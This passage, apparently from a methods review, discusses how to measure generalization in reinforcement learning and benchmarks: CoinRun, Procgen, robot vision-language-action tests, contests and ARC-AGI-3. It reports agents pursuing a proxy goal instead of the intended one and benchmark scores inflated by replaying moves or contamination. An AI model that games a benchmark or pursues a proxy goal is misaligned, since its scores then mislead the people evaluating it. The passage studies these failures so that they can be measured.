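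A test like this needs a baseline for accidental collection, because an agent that ignores the coin often touches it anyway. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that cycled through three rightward moves without using the screen image collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

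Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels substantially improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to a theme test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. A visual theme usually changes colour and shape together, so a failure on a new theme cannot show which one the agent relied on.

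*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formally defines which levels can expose a wrong goal. It compares the true goal, such as reaching the coin, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end. A level is non-distinguishing if every best strategy for the proxy is also a best strategy for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some best strategy for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. All ordinary CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing for these two goals.

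If levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough in training, an agent can provably pursue the proxy everywhere and still come within the allowed margin of the best training return. The same reasoning applies to test sets. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the test levels have a moved coin, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, which is easy to miss. Researchers who add such levels to a test should therefore report scores on those levels separately.

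### Robots with new backgrounds and lighting

The largest recent tests of visual shifts use vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera pictures and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by copying recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but testing them poses the same problem. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and built 10,030 variants that each change one of seven factors.

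Two papers from October 2026 use the same variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a model called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tests a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in per cent for models that had no further training on the changed scenes.

| Model | Original tasks | New background | New lighting | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, in Fei and colleagues | 76.5 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
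| π0, in Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, in Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 56.4 |
| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 65.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 60.9 |

The best models now lose only a few points when the background changes, unlike the game agents of 2019 and 2020, but they still lose 30 points or more when the camera moves. A single "visual generalization" score would hide this difference. However, *RoboSeed* warns that the categories are not equally difficult. The new camera positions may be larger changes than the new backgrounds.

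Part of the robustness comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without it did just as well on new backgrounds (93.6%), but fell to 76.8% under new lighting and 10.4% with a moved main camera. Fei and colleagues suggest that the close-up view changes little when the lighting changes. A report on a visual shift should therefore list every camera and whether the shift affected it.

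The tests also found failures similar to the one with the moved coin. Several models performed well when extra objects were added to the scene but failed much more often when the target object was in a new place. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often still carried out the original task.

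Testing one factor at a time gives too favourable a picture of what happens when several change together. For pairs of changes, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times per condition and compared all four cells of the two-by-two design. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as

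$$s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}.$$

The interaction between the two changes is zero if each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. It was consistently negative, so the two changes together reduced success more than their separate results predict. Calculating it requires results for all four combinations (neither change, each one alone, and both).

Papers should also give the number of trials in each category. *RoboSeed* does, and also reports that three tasks with conflicting success labels could move its overall score of 80.03% to between 80.01% and 80.04%. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall, pooled over seven categories, which include the three shifts in the table and object layout, where it scores 58.4%. If the categories were equally large, perfect scores in the other three would bring the overall figure only to about 86%, so either the categories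 differ a lot in size or one of the numbers is wrong.

Real robots allow far fewer trials than simulation. *Mask World Model* (2026) tests four tasks with unseen tablecloths, lighting and object colours, using 20 trials for each task and change. With only 80 trials per change, the 56.3% success rate under new lighting has a 95% interval of about ±11 points, even for those four tasks alone. In simulation, *Learning to See and Act* (2025) changes one factor at a time, such as light colour or table texture, and runs 25 episodes on each of ten tasks, or 250 per factor.

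*Mask World Model* also reports how much of its original success rate a robot retains under the changes. Like the generalization gap, this figure can make a weak policy look better than it is. A robot whose success rate falls from 40% to 30% retains 75% of it, while one whose rate falls from 90% to 60% retains only 67%, although it succeeds twice as often in the changed scenes.

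## What does a reported generalization gap describe?

Agents of very different quality can have almost the same generalization gap. In CoinRun, the shallow network trained on 16,000 levels had a slightly smaller gap than the deep network trained on 4,000 (1.7 percentage points versus 1.8), but it finished 87.6% of held-out levels, while the deep network finished 95.9%.

### Small gaps and weak agents

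The generalization gap is also small when an agent scores badly on both training and held-out levels, as Cobbe and colleagues saw in some Procgen games.

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) explains why this happens. It proves a limit on the gap for a policy $\pi$ trained on a set of levels $L$:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,\mathrm{MI}(L,\pi)}.$$

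Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ limits how much expected returns can vary, and $\mathrm{MI}(L,\pi)$ measures how much information the policy carries about which training level it is on. If the policy carries no such information, its gap is at most zero, whether it plays well or has learned nothing.

In the same study, the researchers compared several ways of choosing which Procgen levels an agent should practise next. The method that aimed directly at reducing $\mathrm{MI}$ produced the smallest gap, but it lowered training scores so much that the agents were worse overall.

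In the study's grid-world experiments, some agents trained on levels from their own generators. They did well on those levels but badly on both the original training set and the held-out levels. Their gap was small because the researchers calculated it using the original set rather than the generated levels. A paper should therefore say which levels it counts as training levels if the agent also trained on others.

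Kirk and colleagues give the best argument for reporting the gap anyway. Benchmark games differ from the tasks people want agents to do, so a user might prefer an algorithm whose score drops little on new levels, even if its test score is lower. They suggest using the gap to distinguish algorithms with similar test scores, or to compare algorithms when predictable performance matters more than high average performance. Both uses assume that the agents can play the game.

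### Measuring the random floor

Keshari proposes comparing every gap with a random floor, which is the return from uniformly random actions on the same levels, measured with the same test code. To show what difference this makes, Keshari trained six PPO agents on each of eight Procgen games, three with each of two network designs, using 200 easy levels and 8 million steps.

Each finished agent played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on a pool of 100 held-out levels. It did this twice, once sampling from its action probabilities and once always taking its most probable action (greedy play). The random agent played the same draws of levels.

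The table gives mean returns on held-out levels. The last column is the published score of an agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the screen hidden.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Trained without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 2.5 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −1.5 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 5 |
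| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.5 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.5 |

With sampled actions, the agents scored clearly above the floor in five games. They probably did in BigFish and BossFight too, but six runs were too few to be sure after Keshari corrected for testing eight games. In Heist, which pays 10 for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, the agents finished about 29% of held-out levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

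The data show only that any advantage the Heist agents have over random play is small. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points fewer levels finished to 3 points more. A separate test for equality was also inconclusive, so the agents may not be exactly as good as random play.

### Two identical gaps with different meanings

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap when the agents sample their actions.

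| Game and action rule | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Miner, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Miner, random play | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Heist, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Heist, random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The Miner agents scored 6.24 above the floor on training levels and 4.76 above it on held-out levels, so they kept about three quarters of what they had learned. The Heist agents scored only 0.88 above the floor on training levels and slightly below it on held-out levels. Their gap of 1.54 is therefore almost no evidence of how well a skill transfers, because they had barely learned a skill.

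Random play has a generalization gap of 0.39 in Heist even though it involves no learning. This gap is probably due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.34, but the held-out levels could also be slightly harder. Measuring random play on both sets of levels lets a reader subtract its gap from the trained agent's, which reduces the Heist gap from 1.54 to 1.15.

In the longer Heist runs, only the training score rose, which widened the gap to 3.94. A reader who saw only the gaps might conclude that longer training had damaged the agents' ability to generalize, but the agents had no such ability before the extra training.

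Comparing two methods' gaps can mislead for the same reason. In the longer Heist runs, the standard network's gap was significantly larger than the alternative design's, by 1.06. But both designs scored close to the floor on held-out levels, so Keshari calls the result weak evidence about generalization. In StarPilot, the gaps also differed significantly after 25 million steps, but the held-out scores were about the same. The design with the smaller gap had scored lower on the training levels.

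### Why the action rule changes the result

In Miner, the same trained networks scored about five times the random floor when they sampled their actions and about half the floor when they played greedily. The greedy score was below the floor in all six runs. Greedy play also cut the generalization gap by more than half in both Miner and Heist, although it made the agents much worse.

One possible reason is that greedy agents get stuck. A standard Procgen agent sees only the current frame and has no memory, and levels have no randomness. Suppose the agent reaches a dead end and assigns a 10% probability to the action that leads out. If it samples its actions, it escapes after ten tries on average. If it acts greedily and its most probable action leaves the frame unchanged, it repeats that action until time runs out.

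Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its type. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. When a trained DQN agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same guess at every step.

The best approach for an agent without memory is to guess at random, but not uniformly. Suppose the agent should believe that label $y$ is correct with probability $p_y$, and it guesses that label with probability $q_y$ each time. If $y$ is correct, it will need $1/q_y$ guesses on average, so the expected number of guesses is

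$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y}, \quad\text{which is smallest when } q_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}.$$

With two labels whose probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36, an agent without memory should guess them 57% and 43% of the time, which takes 1.96 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the likelier label is right on its first guess 64% of the time and otherwise never right. An agent with memory can try the likelier label first and then the other, which takes 1.36 guesses on average.

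An agent doesn't need randomness on a level it knows perfectly, but Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory generally does on unfamiliar levels, because it can't be sure what kind of level it is in. They also show that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, since the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be at that moment.

### The explanation Keshari tested

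The second possible reason is specific to Procgen. Its games share a set of 15 actions, many of which do the same thing. In Miner, for example, the three actions that move left have identical effects. If an agent gives each of them a probability of 15% and gives moving down 25%, greedy play moves down, even though the total probability of moving left is 45%.

Keshari identified the equivalent actions by copying 400 game states per game, trying every action from each, and comparing what happened over five steps. A modified greedy rule then summed the probabilities of equivalent actions and chose the most probable group. This changed the type of action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the modified rule was not significantly better than ordinary greedy play in any of the eight games. Its held-out return was 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist, both still below the floor.

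The result supports the explanation that greedy agents get stuck, but doesn't prove it. The groups may also be imperfect, since Keshari identified them from states that random play reaches. In StarPilot, where grouping should have made little difference, the modified rule lowered the return from 17.89 to 14.70. Counting how often greedy agents return to an identical picture would test the explanation more directly.

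### Neither rule is always better

Greedy play scored higher than sampling in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs, so no correction factor would convert between greedy and sampled scores.

Atari results are also mixed. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 PPO agents on eight Atari games and tested each one under 11 action rules. Greedy play was best in three games, and rules with some randomness were best in the other five, improving on greedy play by more than 57% in Breakout. Jang et al. recommend tuning the amount of randomness on held-out seeds. This would make the action rule another hyperparameter, so the final score should come from levels not used to choose it.

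Some methods rely on randomness during testing. The ExpGen algorithm in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) trains several policies to collect reward and one to explore. When the reward-collecting policies disagree about what to do, the agent takes an exploratory action. ExpGen did well across Procgen, but testing it greedily would remove the randomness it relies on.

Sampled and greedy action selection should give similar results when an agent strongly prefers one action. Entropy, $H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, measures how spread out the action probabilities are. For 15 actions, it ranges from zero (one certain action) to 2.71 (all equally likely). In Keshari's study, StarPilot agents had the lowest entropy, 1.79, and their sampled and greedy scores differed only within noise. Heist agents had the highest entropy, 2.57.

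However, entropy is a poor substitute for measuring the floor. Miner agents had a sampled score far above chance, even though their entropy was 2.09, about 77% of the maximum. About two thirds of that entropy came from spreading probability across actions with the same effect.

### What published code does

Keshari also checked the test code of 12 Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025. Eleven of the projects tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for PPO and similar agents. Only two specified sampling explicitly, while three got it from a function's default setting and six reused the training code, which samples so that agents can explore.

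Someone using different software could easily learn the opposite rule. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide for the popular library Stable-Baselines3, advises users to try greedy play for PPO because it "frequently leads to better performance". Two researchers could therefore test identical Miner agents, each following the usual practice for their own software, and report returns of 5.93 and 0.60.

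Other default settings cause similar problems. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that two common software packages end an Atari training episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over. Changing this setting had a large effect on DQN's scores.

### A finished agent or a running average

The six projects that reused their training code also reported a running average of recent held-out episodes, collected while the agent was still learning. These episodes did not affect training, so the test levels remained unseen. But under the standard easy protocol, PPO produces about 1,500 versions of an agent, and a running average combines results from several of them.

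The average will be lower than the final version's score if the agent is still improving, and higher if its performance on new levels is getting worse. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 levels of the Procgen game Maze, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network it started from.

All six projects calculated their training scores the same way, so the gap is at least a fair comparison between two similar averages. However, nobody can check it by testing a saved agent, because no single agent produced it. Keshari didn't measure how far these averages differ from the scores of finished agents. The audit also covers only released code, and the published results may have come from other scripts.

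Even when researchers test a single saved agent, the gap depends on which checkpoint they choose. In FruitBot, the gap was 1.22 after 8 million steps and 5.92 after 25 million, as the training score rose from 24.10 to 26.88 and the held-out score fell from 22.89 to 20.96. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, which may explain part of the change.

### Is random play too easy to beat?

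An agent can beat random play without learning much. Procgen's normalised scores use a stricter minimum, the score of an agent trained with the screen hidden. This agent can't react to anything, but it can still learn which buttons work best on average, such as those for moving right and jumping in CoinRun. It finishes about half of CoinRun levels, while random play finishes about a third.

By this standard, several of Keshari's agents look much weaker. The Dodgeball agents clearly beat random play, but their held-out return of 1.09 was below the 1.5 of an agent that couldn't see. The CoinRun, BigFish and BossFight agents scored only slightly above this minimum. Sampled play clearly beat the floor in five games, but the agents showed substantial skill on new levels in only three of them: StarPilot, FruitBot and Miner.

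The published minimum scores are rounded and come from different test code, so they are unreliable for close comparisons. Measuring the random floor takes minutes, while training an agent without the screen takes a full training run for each game. A paper should always report the floor, and add the stricter comparison with an agent trained without the screen when its own agents score close to the floor.

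### How far Keshari's results apply

The agents in the main experiment were weak, with a mean normalised score of only 0.19 on held-out levels. Their training was short and lacked the reward scaling that standard PPO code uses. Better-trained agents usually put more probability on a single action, so the two action rules may differ less for them.

The longer runs covered only StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist, so it is unclear whether Miner's reversal would persist with the full training time. In Heist, greedy play still scored below the random floor. The study tested only PPO, on the easy version of half of Procgen's games.

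Keshari chose the statistical tests after seeing the first results and discloses that this affected one count. With a simpler test, greedy play would have been at or below the floor in three games instead of significantly below it in two. Both tests gave the same results for Miner and Heist.

### What to report with a gap

Every reported gap needs the two scores behind it, the random floor on both sets of levels, the action rule, and the checkpoint the researchers tested. If a score is a running average, researchers should report that and the number of episodes it covers. For the longer Heist runs, a complete entry would read: "mean return 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels, gap 3.94; random floor 3.54 and 3.15; sampled actions; final checkpoints of 12 agents after 25 million steps".

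## How can a test set stay unseen and still be repeatable?

Researchers can repeat someone else's test on held-out levels only if they know which levels it used. But once the levels are public, anyone can train on them or adjust a method until it scores well on them, which makes later scores weaker evidence of how well a method handles new levels.

With a large generator, agents memorising the test levels is a smaller risk than researchers choosing agents by their test scores. The common Procgen test on levels from 200 upwards covers billions of levels, far more than any agent can practise. But researchers can try many versions of a method and publish the one with the highest held-out score, which uses the test levels to choose the agent even though no agent trained on them.

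### Choosing by held-out score

Suppose a researcher tries 20 hyperparameter settings, all of which produce agents with a true pass rate of 70% on new levels. The researcher tests each setting on its own random draw of 100 held-out levels, so each measured pass rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winning setting appears to pass about 79% of levels, though it would average 70% on 100 fresh ones.

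Testing on 10,000 levels cuts this exaggeration to less than a point, but it doesn't remove luck in training. A researcher who trains one agent per setting will still tend to pick a setting whose agent happened to turn out well. Choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates a score in the same way, as with the 23.6 floors one team reported for Obstacle Tower.

Adding test levels does not solve a second problem. If an agent trains on 200 levels but a researcher chose its settings by comparing scores on 10,000 others, the result depends on information from 10,200 levels. Someone with only 200 levels could not have made the same choice.

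In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how misleading tuned scores can be. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which a simulated two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The score is roughly the number of steps this takes, so lower is better. They tuned PPO automatically, using one to ten seeds to judge each setting, then trained new agents with the chosen settings on other seeds. The table shows two of their tuning methods. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB tries many settings in short training runs and continues with the best.

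| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB's chosen settings did three to six times worse on new seeds. Acrobot episodes normally stop after 500 steps, so an average of 465 means that the new agents usually failed. DEHB may have suffered more than random search because it compares more settings and so has more chances to pick a lucky one. Using more tuning seeds brought the scores on tuning seeds and new seeds closer for random search, but did not fix the problem for DEHB.

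Eimer and colleagues saw the same effect on Procgen. In BigFish, the settings chosen by one tuning method did about five times worse on new seeds. Their paper is unclear about the number of test seeds in the Acrobot experiment, which is five in the text but ten in the table caption.

Tuning on few seeds also makes conclusions less stable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that each tuned algorithms on two of six environments and then compared them on all six. The conclusions varied more between experiments when tuning used three seeds than when it used 100.

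### Training, validation and test levels

Machine-learning researchers usually address this by dividing the data into three sets. They train agents on the training levels, compare settings, checkpoints and methods on the validation levels as often as they like, and use the test levels once, after making every choice. Eimer and colleagues recommend the same separation for agent seeds, with one set for tuning and another for training and testing new agents.

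Validation levels can be set aside from the training levels or generated separately. To find out what a method can do with only 200 levels, a researcher can train on 160 of them, validate on the other 40, and then train the final agents on all 200. But 40 levels give a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about ±14 points for an agent that passes 70% of levels. Generating another 1,000 levels for validation gives a more precise comparison, but the researcher should then report using them to choose settings.

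Researchers who test on a held-out theme also need a separate validation theme, because the settings that work best on new levels in familiar themes may not work best on a new theme. With Obstacle Tower's five themes, they could train on three, validate on the fourth and test on the fifth.

Not all Procgen studies keep separate validation levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) trained four agents per game for each hyperparameter setting and compared the settings by mean test return across the 16 games, so the test levels served as validation levels. It did not normalise the returns, so games with large returns counted for more. This is a single example and does not show how common the practice is.

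Studies also differ in whether the test range includes the training levels, though this matters less. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests on the full distribution of levels, including the 200 training levels, while *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* excludes them. The chance that a random test level is one of the 200 is about one in 21 million, so the scores are comparable. If the pool had only 1,000 levels, though, a fifth of the test episodes would be on training levels.

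Because a generator can always make more levels, researchers can also wait until the agents are final before drawing the test seeds, then publish the seeds with the results. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on the contest platform AIcrowd, the organisers of a contest on small neural networks describe a similar plan. They would score the finalists on a fresh test set built from private seeds and large enough to separate entries with similar scores, and only these scores would determine the prizes.

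### The Obstacle Tower Challenge

In 2019, Unity ran a six-month public contest in which entrants had 100 towers for training and Unity tested their agents on five secret ones. Unity received close to 3,000 agents. The best averaged 19.4 floors, the second 16 and the third 13.2, while Unity's baseline agents had averaged just over three.

Unity withheld the game's source code until the contest ended so that nobody could reverse-engineer the task or the evaluation. It then released the code under an open licence, which lets other researchers build similar tests. Its announcement does not list the five hidden seeds, so readers cannot use the announcement alone to repeat the contest's own test.

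Keeping the test towers secret prevented entrants from training on them, but not from overfitting to the 100 training towers. Songbin Choi, who came third, trained on all 100, kept none for validation, and suspected that the agent had overfitted.

The ranking below the top three is uncertain because there were only five test towers. All six published averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each agent climbed each tower once. In that case, fourth place (10.8 floors) and fifth place (10.0) were four floors apart in total.

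The entries also differed in much more than their algorithms. The second-placed team trained for 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as Juliani and colleagues used, and the winner's agent first learned to imitate human players. The results therefore show what skilled teams could achieve with 100 towers, but not which algorithm learns most from the same training. They also don't show how agents handle unfamiliar themes, because the contest didn't include any.

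### The 2020 Procgen competition

The Procgen competition at NeurIPS 2020 also controlled training. AIcrowd, which hosted it, allowed 8 million steps per game and two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalization track, agents could train on only 200 levels of each game.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which entrants submitted code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran it. The final evaluation used the 16 public games and four hidden ones made for the competition. Each agent played 1,000 randomly drawn levels.

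Entrants could not train agents on the hidden games, so the organisers had to train every entry from scratch. Entrants also could not use those games to choose their settings. The hidden games therefore tested whether an algorithm and its settings worked on new games, whereas held-out levels test whether a trained agent works on new levels.

Ten teams reached the final. The table gives the mean normalised score over all 20 games for some of these teams, with the rank in brackets. Agents in the sample-efficiency track could train on unlimited levels.

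| Entry | Starting algorithm | Generalization track | Sample-efficiency track |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO | 0.608 (1) | 0.768 (1) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 (2) | 0.670 (7) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O, which also reuses old experience | 0.445 (8) | 0.734 (2) |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 (11) | 0.370 (11) |

The ten finalists' rankings in the two tracks were only weakly correlated (rank correlation about 0.3). Learning quickly from unlimited levels was therefore a poor predictor of learning well from 200, although some of the difference may be because teams could submit different code to each track.

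The MSRL team kept the basic PPO algorithm, but penalised large weights and searched extensively for good hyperparameters and network sizes. Its score was more than two and a half times that of the organisers' PPO. A new method that beat that baseline by the same margin might owe its whole advantage to tuning.

The design had some weaknesses:

- The ranking table combines all 20 games, so it can't show how much worse the entries did on the hidden ones.
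- The hidden games counted for half the score in the first two main rounds, but only a fifth in the final, where all 20 games had equal weight.
- AIcrowd planned to show scores on one hidden game on the second-round leaderboard, so entrants could have tuned to it without seeing it.
- AIcrowd's rules promised to average each finalist's score over three training runs, but the published formula takes the highest of the three. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which favours erratic methods.

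The organisers also had to run everyone's code, evaluating 4,805 submissions and producing more than 172,000 trained checkpoints. Few research groups could do this for their own comparisons, but any group can tune on some games and test the chosen settings on others.

### Private games in 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player, now usually a language model, has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for an annual competition.

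The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules. The foundation believes developers had trained models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its older benchmarks, so keeping the test puzzles secret was no longer enough. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, for example, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

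Official rankings leave out scores on the public games. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replays its best sequence in Atari. More sophisticated systems have reached similar scores. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes one that got 100% on all 25 games, but only after its author had developed it on those games. An earlier perfect run was invalid because the game's source code had leaked.

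Public scores can be poor predictors of private ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a system that averaged 72.5 on the public games and 16.53 on the competition's private ones. The private games are harder and the two scores use different measures, so the drop doesn't reflect overfitting alone.

Private games can also leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to keep the data but accepts that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at launch, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

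Keeping the games private doesn't keep the other test conditions the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. One carries forward only the notes the model saves, and the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. On the same private games and effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with the first and 98.6% with the second. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

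Outside researchers can't repeat a test on games they don't have. *Continual-ARC* (2026) used AI agents to write 28 new games and kept 25, including ten for held-out tests. It selected games to be about as hard as the public ones for Kimi, a language model, which solved 28% of the stages in both sets. When Kimi ran on its developer's own servers instead, it solved 27% of the new stages and 33% of the public ones. The difference could be chance, but it could also come from where the model ran, so a report should state that too.

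### What a repeatable report records

Publishing the seeds is not enough to make a test repeatable. A report should also record the following:

- **Generator version.** A seed rebuilds the same level only with the same version of the generator. Obstacle Tower 1.0 and 2.0 differ in floors and themes, so the same seed can mean two different towers.
- **Difficulty setting.** The same Procgen seed gives different levels on easy and hard.
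- **Exact level ranges.** "200 training levels" could mean any 200, so a report needs the first and last seed of each set: training, validation and test.
- **All three kinds of seed.** Even with the same agent seed, training can turn out differently on other hardware, so researchers should publish the trained agents too.
- **Step budget.** The competition's PPO baseline scored 0.20 after 8 million steps, compared with about 0.33 for PPO after the usual 25 million, though the code also differs.
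- **Tuning budget.** This means the number of settings tried, the agents trained per setting and the levels used to compare them, for the baselines as well as the new method. Eimer and colleagues note that the designers of IDAAC, a Procgen method, used 810 tuning runs. Automatic tuning matched or beat their settings on three games with at most 64.
- **Code and computing limits.** The test code matters as much as the training code, because it determines the action rule and the random floor. If there was a time limit, the report should name the hardware, since a slower machine gets less training done.

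### A sample report

This imaginary experiment tests whether changing the colours at random during training helps PPO finish new CoinRun levels. All the results are invented. A mean return of 7.3 means that agents finished 73% of levels.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generator | Procgen 0.10.7, CoinRun, easy |
| Training levels | 200 per agent: seeds 0–199 for agent 1, 200–399 for agent 2, and so on up to 3,800–3,999 for agent 20; the same 20 sets for both methods |
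| Validation levels | seeds 10,000–10,999 |
| Test levels | seeds 20,000–20,999, for a single test after all choices were final |
| Held-out themes | none |
| Agent seeds | 101–103 for tuning, 1–20 for the final agents |
| Evaluation seed | 7 |
| Step budget | 25 million per agent, with 64 parallel copies of the game |
| Tuning budget | for each method, 8 settings with 3 agents each (24 runs), training on seeds 4,000–4,199 and choosing by mean return on the validation levels |
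| Test procedure | final checkpoint, frozen weights, sampled actions; one episode per test level and five per training level |
| Random floor | 3.3 on training levels, 3.3 on test levels |
| Plain PPO | 9.4 on training levels, 7.3 on test levels, gap 2.1 |
| PPO with colour changes | 9.1 on training levels, 7.9 on test levels, gap 1.2 |
| Difference on test levels | 0.6, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.9 |
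| What the interval covers | luck in training and the choice of training levels, but not the choice of test levels |
| Published files | training and test code, library versions, all 40 final agents, and every agent's score on every level |

The interval is calculated from the 20 differences between agents that trained on the same levels. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.7. The report supports the claim that colour changes increase the share of new easy CoinRun levels that PPO finishes by about six percentage points, after 25 million steps on 200 levels. It should add that the settings were chosen using 1,200 other levels. It supports no claim about new themes or other games.

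The experiment takes 88 training runs, 48 of them for tuning. At the 2019 speed of about three hours each, the runs take 11 days on one processor. Other researchers can use seeds 20,000 to 20,999 to check the result, but anyone who develops the method further should test it on new seeds.
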